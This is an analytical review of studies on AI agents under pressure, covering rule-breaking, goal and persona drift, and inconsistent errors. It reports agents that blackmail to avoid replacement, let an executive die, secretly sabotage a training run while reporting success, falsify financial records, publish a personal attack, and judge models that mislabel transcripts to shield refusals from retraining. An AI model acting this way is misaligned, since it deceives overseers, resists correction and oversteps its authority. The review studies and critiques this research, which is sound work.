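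Jiang and Tang also asked agents to criticise their own plans before acting. GPT-4o's drop in adherence grew from 0.166 to 0.180, and they suggest that reflection helped it produce a better justification for breaking the rule. A difference of 0.014 is too small to support that, and the same step slightly reduced the drop for Qwen3-32B.

### Shielding the planner

If agents break rules because of pressure, hiding the pressure should help. Jiang and Tang tried this with a method they call pressure isolation. One call to the model condenses the user's messages and the tool errors into a neutral summary, and a second call plans the next step from that summary alone.

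| | Drop in adherence, ordinary agent | Drop with isolation | Adherence under high pressure, ordinary → isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.130 | 0.047 | 0.328 → 0.354 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.224 | 0.125 | 0.468 → 0.558 |
| GPT-4o | 0.166 | 0.146 | 0.545 → 0.561 |

Jiang and Tang say these results confirm that violations come from perceived pressure rather than task difficulty. But only Gemini improved substantially with isolation. For GPT-4o, the model that best fits their theory, 88 percent of the drop in adherence remained. Part of Qwen3-32B's improvement arose because isolation also lowered its adherence under low pressure, from 0.458 to 0.401, which left less room for a drop.

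Even Gemini's improvement has two possible explanations, because the summary removes both the urgent language that could tempt a model to break the rule and the pages of error messages that could overload it. Temptation could equally explain why GPT-4o barely improved, since a planner that reads "arrive by 09:00, no flights, no train before 14:00" no longer sees the pleading but still has to choose between the goal and the rule. To separate these explanations, a researcher could keep the summary and change only the consequences of missing the deadline.

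### Pressure as a ratio

In a later paper, Jiang, Luo and Tang (2026), in *Agentic Pressure*, turned the idea into a formula. Pressure at step t is

P_t = σ( (W / r_t) × M )

where W is the work still required, r_t is the number of steps or other resources left, and M is a multiplier of at least 1 for social urging. The function σ describes how sensitive a particular model is. The agent then picks the action a with the lowest loss:

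L(a) = P_t × (estimated chance that a fails) + λ × (1 if a breaks a rule, otherwise 0)

Here λ is the penalty that the agent attaches to breaking a rule. If refusing is certain to fail the task, its loss is P_t. If breaking the rule fails with probability q, its loss is P_t × q + λ. The agent therefore breaks the rule when

P_t × (1 − q) > λ

and when breaking the rule is sure to work, this becomes P_t > λ, the condition that Jiang and colleagues give for what they call collapse.

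As an invented example, suppose σ leaves its input unchanged and the penalty λ is 3. An agent with 10 units of work and 20 steps left is under a pressure of 0.5. If failing tools double the work to 20 units and leave only 8 steps, the pressure rises to 2.5, which is still below the penalty, so the agent refuses. If the user's pleading multiplies that pressure by 1.5, it reaches 3.75 and the agent breaks the rule. This matches the two Tokyo runs.

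Jiang and colleagues claim that pressure rises toward infinity as resources run out, even in a task with no obstacles, and that drift away from the rules is therefore inevitable. Their own formula doesn't imply this. Without obstacles, the remaining work shrinks along with the remaining steps. An agent that starts with 10 units of work and 20 steps has 5 units and 15 steps left after five steps, so its pressure has fallen from 0.5 to 0.33. Even with obstacles, the ratio of work to steps stays finite as long as a step remains and some permitted route exists, so a large enough penalty would keep the agent within the rules. In an impossible task the required work has no limit, and whether a penalty can still keep the agent within the rules depends on whether σ levels off.

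The paper describes its equations as conceptual abstractions that aren't meant for numerical calculation. It doesn't estimate λ or σ for any model, and its results table repeats the figures from the earlier experiment. The formula states the theory compactly but has not yet been tested separately.

In Jiang and colleagues' formula, λ stands for how strongly the agent is disposed to keep the rule, and raising it prevents the violation. By this formula the limit is motivational, although the talk of inevitability makes the cause sound structural and Jiang and colleagues blame an architecture that can't keep pressure out of decisions. The deadline and the broken tools are parts of the environment that create the conflict, but the outcome depends on how much weight the agent gives to the rule and to the task.

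The formula also suggests a remedy that Jiang and colleagues hardly discuss. Refusing has a high loss only because the agent counts it as a failure. If the agent counted a justified refusal as an acceptable result, the loss would be close to zero, and no amount of pressure would make breaking the rule the better option. GPT-5 and o3 behaved roughly this way in *ImpossibleBench*, where both cheated much less once they could stop and flag a faulty task.

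### A safe tool that never works

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger test of the same conflict. It has 5,874 tasks involving cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI systems that copy themselves or gain power. Each agent gets a safe tool and a harmful one, both simulated. The agent's instructions name the harmful tool, warn against using it and describe the damage it would do. The safe tool always returns an error, and the agent learns that the error isn't its fault.

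If the agent hasn't used the harmful tool after twelve turns, or if it gives up, it receives a message that increases the pressure. Depending on the task, the messages tighten a deadline, report financial losses, cut resources, threaten to replace the agent, offer it more authority or hint that nobody is watching. The twelve messages come from increasingly senior people. The run ends when the agent calls the harmful tool or has held out through the last message.

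| Runs in which the agent used the harmful tool (%) | Before any pressure | By the end of the messages | By the end, with a harmless-sounding name |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2 | 10.5 | 40.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6 | 12.2 | 47.1 |
| o4-mini | 7.8 | 15.8 | 59.3 |
| GPT-4o | 4.7 | 46.1 | 61.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7 | 77.8 | 78.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1 | 79.0 | 84.3 |
| Average of 12 models | 18.6 | 46.9 | 64.2 |

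When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models whether they were allowed to use the harmful tool, more than 99 percent of the answers were no, so ignorance of the rule is unlikely to explain these failures. The agents' most common justification was that the task required the tool, though many cited the pressure or argued that the benefits exceeded the risks.

The increase from 18.6 to 46.9 percent looks like the effect of pressure, but the agents in the second column also had many more chances to fail. A run has 13 stages, counting the one before the first message. Suppose that GPT-4o had the same 4.7 percent chance of using the harmful tool at every stage, with no effect of pressure at all. By the end it would have used the tool in

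1 − 0.953^13 = 0.465

or 46.5 percent of runs, almost exactly the 46.1 percent that Sehwag and colleagues observed. Of the twelve models, only Gemini 2.0 Flash did clearly worse than this calculation predicts (77.8 percent against 39).

Pressure may still have affected the others. A model that resists at the first stage probably got a task it finds easy to resist, so without pressure it should become less likely to fail at each later stage. Sehwag and colleagues also report that more than 90 percent of GPT-4o's harmful calls came immediately after a pressure message. But each message also prompts the agent to try again, and a control group that received twelve neutral requests to continue would have shown how much that prompting alone matters.

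When the forbidden tool had a harmless-sounding name, o4-mini used it in 59.3 percent of runs instead of 15.8 percent, although the tool did the same thing and the warning against it was just as explicit. The new name removed a cue that the rule applied without making the tool more useful for the task, so this looks like a failure of learned control. For o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, which resisted pressure best, the name made a much bigger difference than the twelve messages did.

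Agents could also declare that they were giving up, and GPT-4o did so at about half of the stages, but this only triggered the next, more insistent message. An agent that refused twelve times and then gave in counts as a failure. This is a fair test of whether agents keep refusing under repeated pressure, but it provides little evidence about how they behave when users accept a refusal.

Sehwag and colleagues also found almost no correlation (0.10) between models' general ability and their use of harmful tools, which is evidence against Jiang and Tang's view that better reasoning makes agents more vulnerable.

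### Blackmail, and the training that reduced it

The best-known tests of this kind put the agent in conflict with its employer. In June 2025, Anthropic published experiments by Aengus Lynch and colleagues on what they called agentic misalignment. As *I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes the setup, a model had access to a fictional company's emails and learned that its assigned goal conflicted with the company's plans or that the company might replace it. In many runs, the model acted to protect its earlier goal, sometimes through blackmail. In one scenario, which Lynch and colleagues called highly improbable, an executive was trapped in a room that was running out of oxygen, and the agent often let the emergency go unreported.

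Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated why Anthropic's models had done this. They found no sign that training had rewarded it. At the time, nearly all of Claude's safety training consisted of conversations without tool use. They think the model hadn't learned how to behave as an agent, so it fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, treating the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and doing what an AI in such a story might do. In one sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

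If this interpretation is right, the motive was real in that it guided the agent's choices, but it belonged to a role that the scenario suggested. If the agent carried a desire to survive from one task to the next, that desire should not depend much on the agent's name.

Kutasov and colleagues then tried to train the behaviour away. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of runs, averaged over tests that tempted it to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15 percent. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3 percent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised people about their own ethical dilemmas, worked just as well. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's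 principles and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

The most revealing result came from training on conversations about other people's dilemmas, which improved the model's conduct as an agent. The assistant in these conversations used no tools and faced no temptation, so the model got no practice at keeping a rule during a long task. It mostly learned what to value and why, so the improvement is good evidence of a motivational limit, at least in these scenarios.

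According to The Jerusalem Post, Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on its agentic misalignment test, though the company still considers the problem unsolved. Kutasov and colleagues disclose that they trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the test, which makes Haiku 4.5's score less meaningful than it seems. After this training, Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models that had no such training.

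Outside researchers have run into the same difficulty. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran the blackmail scenario and another in which the agent could leak confidential files to a competitor. Every model refused to leak the files. In the blackmail scenario, some answers hit the length limit in the middle of what looked like a refusal. The paper recommends harder, less widely known scenarios because models may have learned to recognise the published ones.

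### Agents that exceed their authority

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) wrote new scenarios for *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* and tested recent models on them. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, adjusted the scenarios until they found failures. The resulting rates show that a behaviour recurs in a model, but can't be used to rank the models or predict how often the behaviour happens in ordinary use.

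In one scenario, an agent worked for an AI company that planned to train away a model's ability to report on its own internal states. The agent had objected, and the project leader had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the training in 19 of 20 runs. In 11 of those runs it acted secretly, for example by ensuring the training had no effect and then reporting that everything had gone well. The 11 other models intervened secretly in only one of 220 runs, but open defiance was much more common among them. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or changed the work without permission in 13 of 20 runs and GPT-5.5 did so in 7, but both told the team.

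The agents seem to have acted on an objection to the experiment. They can't have been trying to finish the task, since they were obstructing it. Gemini reasoned that if it cancelled the training openly, the team would just restart it, which suggests that it understood the decision and chose a way around it. But it also remarked in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be a test, more than any other model did. It secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, too small a difference to show whether the suspicion affected its behavior.

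The same model can exceed its authority in one run and defer too much in the next. In another scenario, the founder of a failing company asked an agent to help him hide a payment to himself from his investors. GPT-5.5 falsified or deleted records for him in 13 of 20 runs. In another run, it worked out what he was doing, passed the information to a lawyer, and warned the investors after he told it to stop. OpenAI's published rules for its models forbid both responses and call for a refusal instead. A model with one fixed ranking of obedience and honesty would be unlikely to vary this much, so its behavior probably also depended on what it noticed in each run.

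Lynch and colleagues also mention a case from outside the laboratory. A volunteer who maintained a widely used programming library rejected an autonomous agent's contribution, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. Nobody had staged the conflict as a test, but a single incident without controlled variations is weak evidence about the cause.

### Changing the label to change the outcome

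Lynch and colleagues' clearest evidence of motive comes from a simpler task, in which they asked models to act as judges. Developers often use models this way to sort large numbers of transcripts. Each judge read one of 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as a request to help run a surveillance system. The judge only had to label whether the model had followed the instruction, and the correct label was always "no".

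The researchers then varied what the judge believed would happen next. In the standard version, developers would use transcripts labelled "non-compliant" to train future models not to behave that way, so an honest label would help eliminate the refusals. In the reversed version, developers would instead train future models not to behave like the transcripts labelled "compliant". Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4 percent of cases in the standard version and 3.3 percent in the reversed one. For Claude Mythos Preview, the rates were 85.6 and 16.7 percent.

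The two versions had the same transcript, question and correct answer, and differed only in what an honest answer would lead to. A judge that couldn't understand the question, or that lost track of it while reading, should have made about as many mistakes in both. Instead, the errors nearly disappeared when an honest answer no longer threatened the refusals. Models from other companies mislabelled far less in the standard version (11.1 percent for GPT-5.5), but they may have had less reason to lie, because the transcripts all showed a Claude model defending values that Claude judges may share.

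A stricter definition of compliance, which stated that even an ethical refusal counts as non-compliant, reduced Mythos Preview's rate from 85.6 to 6.7 percent. Mythos Preview gave no valid label in 75.6 percent of cases, so it mostly didn't switch to the right one. Most such responses from the Claude judges were deliberate refusals. The model was still reluctant after the convenient reading of the rule was removed, so the lower rate mostly doesn't reflect a corrected misunderstanding.

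In a final variation, Lynch and colleagues returned to the looser definition and let the judges decline to label a transcript. Most Claude judges usually declined, but Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong label in 26.7 percent of cases and Opus 4.8 in 16.7 percent. These rates fell to 3.3 percent or less when the consequences were reversed. The judges could have objected honestly by declining, but in the mislabeled cases they gave a false answer that protected the refusals.

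## Drift that follows from the agent's own earlier actions

An agent can also drift from its goal without a motive as visible as the judges'. Everything the agent does goes into its context, and pre-training, the first stage of training, teaches a model to continue whatever text it receives. If a coding agent edits a forbidden file at step 20, that edit is in its context at every later step. The agent can still read the rule and may gain nothing by breaking it again, but the earlier violation now suggests that it will.

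### A fund manager under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, built a stock-trading simulation to measure goal drift. A model acts as the portfolio manager of a fictional firm, and its system prompt sets one goal, either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. In each step, which represents one quarter, the agent reads news and email, looks up forecasts and emissions, and trades with simulated tools. Stocks that serve one goal work against the other, so a program can measure drift from the trades alone.

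In the adversarial condition, the agent spends 30 quarters receiving messages that favor the other goal but contain no orders to change. For example, a pension fund might complain about poor returns to an agent whose job is to cut emissions. Once the agent starts to drift, it receives news praising its new direction.

Arike and colleagues measured drift as the share of its money that an undisturbed agent invests in line with its goal, minus the share that a pressured agent invests that way. A score of 0 means no drift, and 1 is the maximum. When the prompt simply stated the goal, agents with the profit goal scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents with the emissions goal scored between 0.25 and 0.37. A firmer prompt, which called the stated goal the agent's "one and only goal" and told the agent to ignore the other goal, nearly eliminated the drift.

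In the goal-switching condition, the agent's real goal is to cut emissions, but it must first maximise profits until the firm manages a certain sum, then switch without being told. The researchers controlled when the firm reached that sum, so they could vary the length of the profit-maximising phase up to 64 quarters. They then measured drift over the next ten quarters.

Longer detours led to more drift in all four models, despite the firmer prompt. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in its purchases in any of 240 runs, though after the hardest detours it kept some shares it should have sold. Arike and colleagues think the detour makes the task harder because the agent has to break with its past behaviour. An agent that faces only pressure can stay on course by repeating what it did last quarter.

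All four models date from 2024 and newer ones have superseded them, so these scores no longer describe current agents. The experiments on the cause of the drift are still useful.

### Altering the record

Arike and colleagues replaced the whole detour with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. The agents drifted far less in nearly every case, so distance from the instructions, and any fading of attention that comes with it, explains little of the drift. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks, reports a similar pattern in Vending-Bench, where agents run a simulated vending-machine business. Every model had some runs that collapsed into a loop, and the models rarely recovered. These collapses had no clear link to how full the context was.

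In another test, Arike and colleagues kept the user's messages but replaced everything the agent had said and done during the detour with random strings. Agents drifted more when the record contained more of these strings. Random strings contain no argument for profits, so this suggests that the agents were copying their earlier behaviour. But an agent that copies random strings makes no trades, and the score counts that as drift even though the agent hasn't adopted another goal. Arike and colleagues call the result only suggestive because most of the correlations behind it weren't statistically significant.

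They also swapped the records of two models, so that each continued from the other's detour. GPT-4o mini drifted less after Claude 3.5 Sonnet's detours than after its own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had never bought the wrong stocks after its own detours, did so after GPT-4o mini's. Most of these differences weren't significant either, but they raised the question of whether a reliable agent would stay reliable after taking over from a weaker one.

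### Taking over from a weaker agent

Menon and colleagues pursued this question with newer models and a simpler measure of drift:

GD = 0.5 − 0.5 × (aligned − misaligned) / total

Here "aligned" is the money in stocks that serve the agent's goal, "misaligned" is the money in stocks that work against it, and "total" is the whole budget. Suppose an agent has 100 to invest and puts 80 into aligned stocks and 20 into misaligned ones. Its score is

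0.5 − 0.5 × (80 − 20) / 100 = 0.2

The score ranges from 0 for a fully aligned portfolio to 1 for a fully misaligned one. If the agent had left the other 20 in cash, its score would be 0.1. The score measures the current portfolio, so an agent that has drifted can return to 0 by selling the misaligned shares.

The newer models showed almost no drift over 30 quarters of adversarial pressure. Menon and colleagues then had each newer model spend ten quarters continuing a 30-quarter run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted from the profit goal. They tested two of the models with and without written reasoning.

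| | After taking over the drifted run | New goal after a reversal | System prompt against a contrary user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Recovered | Adopted | Always obeyed |
| GPT-5-mini | Recovered | Adopted | Always obeyed |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | Named the goal, recovered partly | Adopted | Rarely obeyed |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Drifted further | Adopted | Rarely obeyed |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | Named the goal, recovered partly | Adopted | Obeyed more often than without reasoning |
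| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Some drift | Not adopted | Rarely obeyed |
| Qwen3-235B | Drifted further | Not adopted | Third best |

Qwen3-235B had dismissed the same kind of pressure when it managed the fund from the start. After the takeover, it wrote approvingly of the fund's commitment to sustainability and kept buying green stocks.

In a harder version, GPT-4o-mini first completed a 32-quarter detour and failed to switch back properly. Ten quarters later, the newer models took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to a score of 0. Most of the others named the right goal and invested new money accordingly but didn't sell the old shares. Qwen3-235B made the same mistake in an ordinary run, after carrying out the detour itself. It identified two holdings as prime candidates for sale but kept them because it had "no explicit sell orders".

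Suppose an agent inherits 100 in the wrong stocks and receives 10 in new money each quarter. If it puts all the new money into the right stocks but sells nothing, after ten quarters it will hold 100 in each and score 0.5 (ignoring price changes). An agent that spent half its money on the wrong stocks from the start would get the same score. Menon and colleagues count the unsold shares as drift because the prompt explicitly told the agent to reinvest old holdings. That's reasonable, but failing to undo an earlier decision is a different fault from repeating it.

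Adding that line to the prompt made a clear difference only for GPT-5-mini. Most of the other models drifted about as much or slightly less with it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted marginally more. The takeover experiments all used the clearer prompt, so this ambiguity can't explain their results.

The evidence has other limits. Each stock-trading experiment had only ten runs. In the experiment where models took over under pressure, all ten continued the same GPT-4o-mini run, so they only show how models responded to one history. Another history might have been easier or harder to abandon. Results also varied a lot between runs of the same model. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that models can sometimes tell that earlier turns in their context weren't their own, so a takeover may not show how an agent would respond to its own drift.

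### Reversing the goal

Menon and colleagues tested how agents respond to their own records. They had each model pursue profits for 15 quarters, then changed the goal in the system prompt to cutting emissions and let the same model continue for ten more. They counted the new goal as adopted if the average drift from the profit goal over those ten quarters exceeded 0.8. Nearly every run followed one goal or the other completely.

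Without written reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B consistently kept pursuing profits. Claude usually switched goals when it reasoned in writing. In one run it wrote that it had been doing "the complete opposite of my mandate" and set out to sell its high-emission stocks.

That remark was mistaken, because the agent had followed its mandate until the researchers changed it. They edited the original prompt without telling the agent, so to the agent it looked as if the prompt had always said to cut emissions and it had ignored this for 15 quarters without anyone objecting. An employee who found such a file might reasonably suspect that the written policy was out of date. Announcing the new goal would have made the test fairer. The agents were also under pressure to favour profits throughout the last ten quarters, so their own record wasn't the only influence on them.

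Training an agent to resist drift could also make it less willing to accept a change of goal like this one.

Menon and colleagues also tested whether drift comes from a general weakness in obeying the system prompt. The system prompt told the agent to maximise profits, and a user message right after it told the agent to minimise emissions. The two GPT models followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B followed it the next most often, although that model had drifted badly after the takeover. The Gemini models rarely followed the system prompt but adopted the reversed goal every time. How well a model obeys the system prompt over a user is therefore a poor predictor of how well it resists drift.

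### The emergency room

The results changed again in a second setting, where the agent sets the order of the queue in a hospital emergency room. Its goal is to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, however ill they are. Reports of deaths, complaints and threats of prosecution put pressure on it to treat the sickest first. Drift is the share of patient pairs in the wrong order.

Most of the newer models kept prioritizing insured patients for 45 steps, though their behavior fluctuated somewhat more than in the stock-trading runs. They also recovered better from GPT-4o-mini's mistakes. After a takeover under pressure, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift. This experiment used only five runs per condition.

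Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. Some mistakes also disappear from the queue as doctors see patients, whereas the wrong shares stay in the portfolio until the agent sells them. Either explanation fits the results better than the idea that agents drift towards what they value. Agents that did so should have found it especially hard to return to a policy that puts an insured patient with a minor complaint ahead of an uninsured one who is dying.

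### Persona drift

A model's persona, the character it presents, can also drift. Li and colleagues observed this in 2024, when a LLaMA model talking to a copy of itself began to adopt the copy's instructions. More recent studies have examined longer conversations and newer models.

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied real coding sessions, donated by volunteers, at several points and asked the model an unrelated question in each copy, such as what its favourite programming language was. In a fresh conversation, a model might reply that it has no preferences, but after hours of coding it might say Python. A judge scored how closely each answer matched the usual assistant style, from 0 to 3. After the real session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower than after a control of meaningless filler text of the same length.

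All 23 models continued the same session with Anthropic's coding agent, so most of them were continuing another model's work. In a larger run on 57 sessions, mainly with Claude Sonnet 5, the shift was already present a tenth of the way through and then declined slightly, whereas it should have grown if each departure had made the next more likely. Shuffled sessions and sessions on unrelated projects had a similar effect, so the shift doesn't depend on one particular history.

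The size of the shift is uncertain because the five judges disagreed even on whether the average was positive or negative. In an extension from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.2 points and GPT-6 hardly at all. Naming a favourite language also breaks no rule set by a user, so this is weak evidence about commitments.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, recorded the internal activity of three open-weight models playing 275 characters. They found a direction in that activity that separates the usual assistant persona from ghosts, bards and other roles. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed close to the assistant persona when they helped with code or writing, but moved away from it when the user was emotionally distressed or pressed them about their own nature.

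The content of the latest user message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply fell along this direction. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends more on that message than on the model's previous position. Users also respond to what the model says, so the two influences are hard to separate, but the model's earlier replies don't seem to be the main cause of drift here.

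Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, tried to correct drift as it happened. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Over 28 turns, the symptoms became less apparent. Repeating the full description of the student slowed the drift by 35 to 38 percent, and a short reminder slowed it by 22 to 27 percent.

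Repeating the description helped less than it should have if the models had merely lost track of it, but each reminder stayed in the context for only one reply, while the drifted conversation remained. Instructions that named the specific behaviours to correct reduced drift by 87 percent. That figure probably overstates the method's effect, because the model that wrote the instructions could see the ratings on the same 18 symptoms that determined the final score.

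The student's first replies were the most in character, so a model that only copied its own earlier replies should have stayed in character. Something else must have started the drift by weakening the persona. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) discusses one possibility, that a model without a human partner settles into whatever character its training reinforced most. For most models, that is a calm and methodical assistant.

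### Imitation, inference or preference

The best evidence for imitation comes from a task in which no goals compete. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each and asked them to keep a running total. If the total is 40 and the next word is worth −7, the answer is 33. The researchers then rewrote the history so that a chosen share of earlier answers was wrong. They scored each new answer only on whether it correctly updated the previous total, so an old mistake didn't automatically make the new answer wrong.

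The more errors the history contained, the more new errors the models made at turn 100. Accuracy fell somewhat even with a flawless history, so length alone does some harm. Larger models were just as susceptible to past errors, but models that reasoned before answering weren't affected. Sinha and colleagues suspect that pre-training is responsible, because in ordinary text an error-filled passage usually continues with more errors. The wrong sums serve no goal a model would have, and users don't seem to be asking for them.

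The drift in the stock-trading results could more plausibly come from an inference about what the user now wants. An agent that takes over a drifted fund sees 30 quarters of green investment and messages praising the change, so it might conclude that the firm has quietly changed its policy. This explanation doesn't fit well with the behavior of several models, which named profit as their current goal and then failed to pursue it. It fits Qwen3-235B better, because that model wrote as if sustainability were the firm's policy. A researcher could test the explanation by removing the praise, or by telling the agent that the earlier trades were mistakes.

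If an agent prefers one value over another, it should drift in one direction. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) looked for this in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, where three coding agents each worked through 12 tasks under a standing rule. In one pair of experiments, the rule was either to anonymise users' records or to leave them intact for analysis, and comments in the code argued for the opposite. When the comments argued for privacy, GPT-5 mini went from never breaking its rule to breaking it almost constantly, but it almost never gave up privacy for more useful data. When its rule instead favoured speed over security checks, it broke the rule in every run by the ninth task.

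This asymmetry is hard to explain by imitation, since an agent that only copied itself would drift as easily in one direction as the other. Preferences also differ between models. Grok Code Fast 1 gave up privacy for more useful data and told the user it had done so. But the agents may have found one side's comments more credible. A notice that auditors have found a privacy breach sounds like a real change of policy, while an equally convincing demand to expose users' data is hard to write. Some agents broke the rule favouring convenience without any pressure, and a second check found no sign that they had planned to, so those violations may be mistakes.

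Preference and imitation can also work together. By the ninth task, GPT-5 mini's context held more comments in favour of security, but also more of its own violations. A preference may have caused the first violation, and the accumulating violations may have made later ones more likely. Replacing the agent's earlier code with code that followed the rule, while keeping the comments, would show how much the earlier violations contributed.

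How much an agent's earlier actions influence it seems to depend largely on learned control. Claude Sonnet 4.5 adopted the reversed goal when it reasoned first and ignored it otherwise, and GPT-5.1 recovered from both of GPT-4o-mini's drifted histories in the stock-trading simulation. For a model without that control, restoring a lost rule may not be enough, because the context still contains examples of breaking it. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, the models became much more accurate when the researchers corrected the history itself.

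## Random lapses and consistent deviations

If an agent breaks a rule because of a competing goal, its violations should serve that goal and recur when the same situation comes up. Violations caused by occasional lapses should show no consistent pattern. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure whether AI models fail by steadily pursuing an outcome nobody intended or by being a "hot mess", taking actions that don't further any goal.

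### Separating bias from variance

The method comes from statistics. A researcher gives a model the same task many times and compares the results with the intended one. Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the intended result, and variance is the spread of single results around that average. Together they make up the error:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

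Error-incoherence is 0 when the model makes the same error every time, and it approaches 1 when almost all of the error comes from inconsistency.

Suppose two agents each break a rule in 40 percent of trials. Breaking the rule scores 1 and keeping it scores 0, so the intended result is always 0. The erratic agent has a 40 percent chance of breaking the rule in every situation. Its average result is 0.4, so its squared bias is 0.4² = 0.16 and its variance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Its error-incoherence, the variance divided by the total error, is 0.24 / 0.40 = 0.6. The predictable agent always breaks the rule in 40 percent of situations and never in the rest. Its result never varies within a situation, so its variance is 0, its squared bias averages 0.40 across situations, and its error-incoherence is 0.

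The failure rate alone would hide this difference. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) criticize ordinary benchmarks for this in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They score consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. The erratic agent would score 0.04 and the predictable one 1. Across 15 models released over two years, they found only small gains in overall reliability, a score that combines consistency with robustness and well-judged confidence.

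Error-incoherence also depends on how often an agent fails, even when its failures follow no pattern. For an agent with the same chance p of breaking the rule in every situation, it equals p(1 − p) / p, or 1 − p. An agent that breaks the rule at random in 5 percent of trials therefore scores 0.95, and one that does so in 90 percent scores 0.1. Hägele and colleagues describe the measure as comparable across error levels, but at least for yes-or-no outcomes, using it to compare agents with very different failure rates can mislead.

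### Longer reasoning, less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 models, taking at least 30 samples per question. The tasks included answering graduate-level science questions, repairing real software, and answering safety questions about topics like being shut down or retrained. They also trained small networks to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function.

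Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average, and found that variance made up a larger share of the error on questions with longer reasoning. In the coding tasks, variance's share of the error also rose with the number of actions. They call this their most robust finding in their summary of the work.

Harder questions take longer and bring more mistakes, but that doesn't explain the finding, because by the arithmetic above, more frequent mistakes alone would lower error-incoherence. The kind of mistake probably changes too. On questions that need little reasoning, the few errors may mostly be ones the model makes nearly every time, while on harder questions it gives different answers in different attempts.

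The researchers also split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts were much less consistent, though about equally accurate. This comparison holds the question fixed, but *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a LessWrong forum post, points out that the question could still explain the difference. Whichever model is reasoning, a short argument may plausibly support only one or two of the possible answers, while a long one can support more.

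The result also does not show that long reasoning causes erratic errors. When Hägele and colleagues raised the models' reasoning budgets, which let them reason for longer, error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. It seems more likely that a model undecided between answers both reasons for longer and answers less consistently.

Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, larger ones made more consistent errors on easy questions and somewhat less consistent errors on the hardest, though the latter trend was noisy. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objected that the paper's abstract emphasises the cases in which larger models were less consistent, although the overall results were mixed at best. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, replied that in two of its three settings, greater intelligence was associated with less consistent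 errors.

Both of those settings provide weak evidence. One is a survey in which 11 people ranked 60 animals, humans, institutions and AI models, some by intelligence and others by coherence. The other is the imitation optimizer, in which bias fell faster than variance as the networks grew. These networks always chose the most probable token, so each would repeat the same path from a given starting point. The variance must therefore come from the 4,096 different starting points, not from repeated attempts at one task. Pooling the predictable agent's trials across situations in this way would raise its error-incoherence from 0 to 0.6.

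Ensembling, which means averaging several answers to the same question, reduced error-incoherence. With o4-mini on the science questions, doubling the number of answers in the average halved the variance and left the bias unchanged. For the erratic agent, averaging eight trials would cut the variance from 0.24 to 0.03 and error-incoherence from 0.6 to 0.16. An agent that acts in the world can rarely average its attempts, because averaging can't restore a file that one attempt deleted.

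### Newer models

Hägele and colleagues ran their experiments in the summer of 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated them on newer models. The closest evidence suggests that some later models make quite consistent errors, at least in short tasks. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) tested four models on 200 questions, running each question ten times per model. The agents had to combine facts from several documents, which they found with simple search tools in about four or five steps.

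| | Correct answers (%) | Different action sequences in ten runs | Gain from a majority vote of three (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5 | 79.6 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 3.2 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7 | 4.2 | 2.0 |

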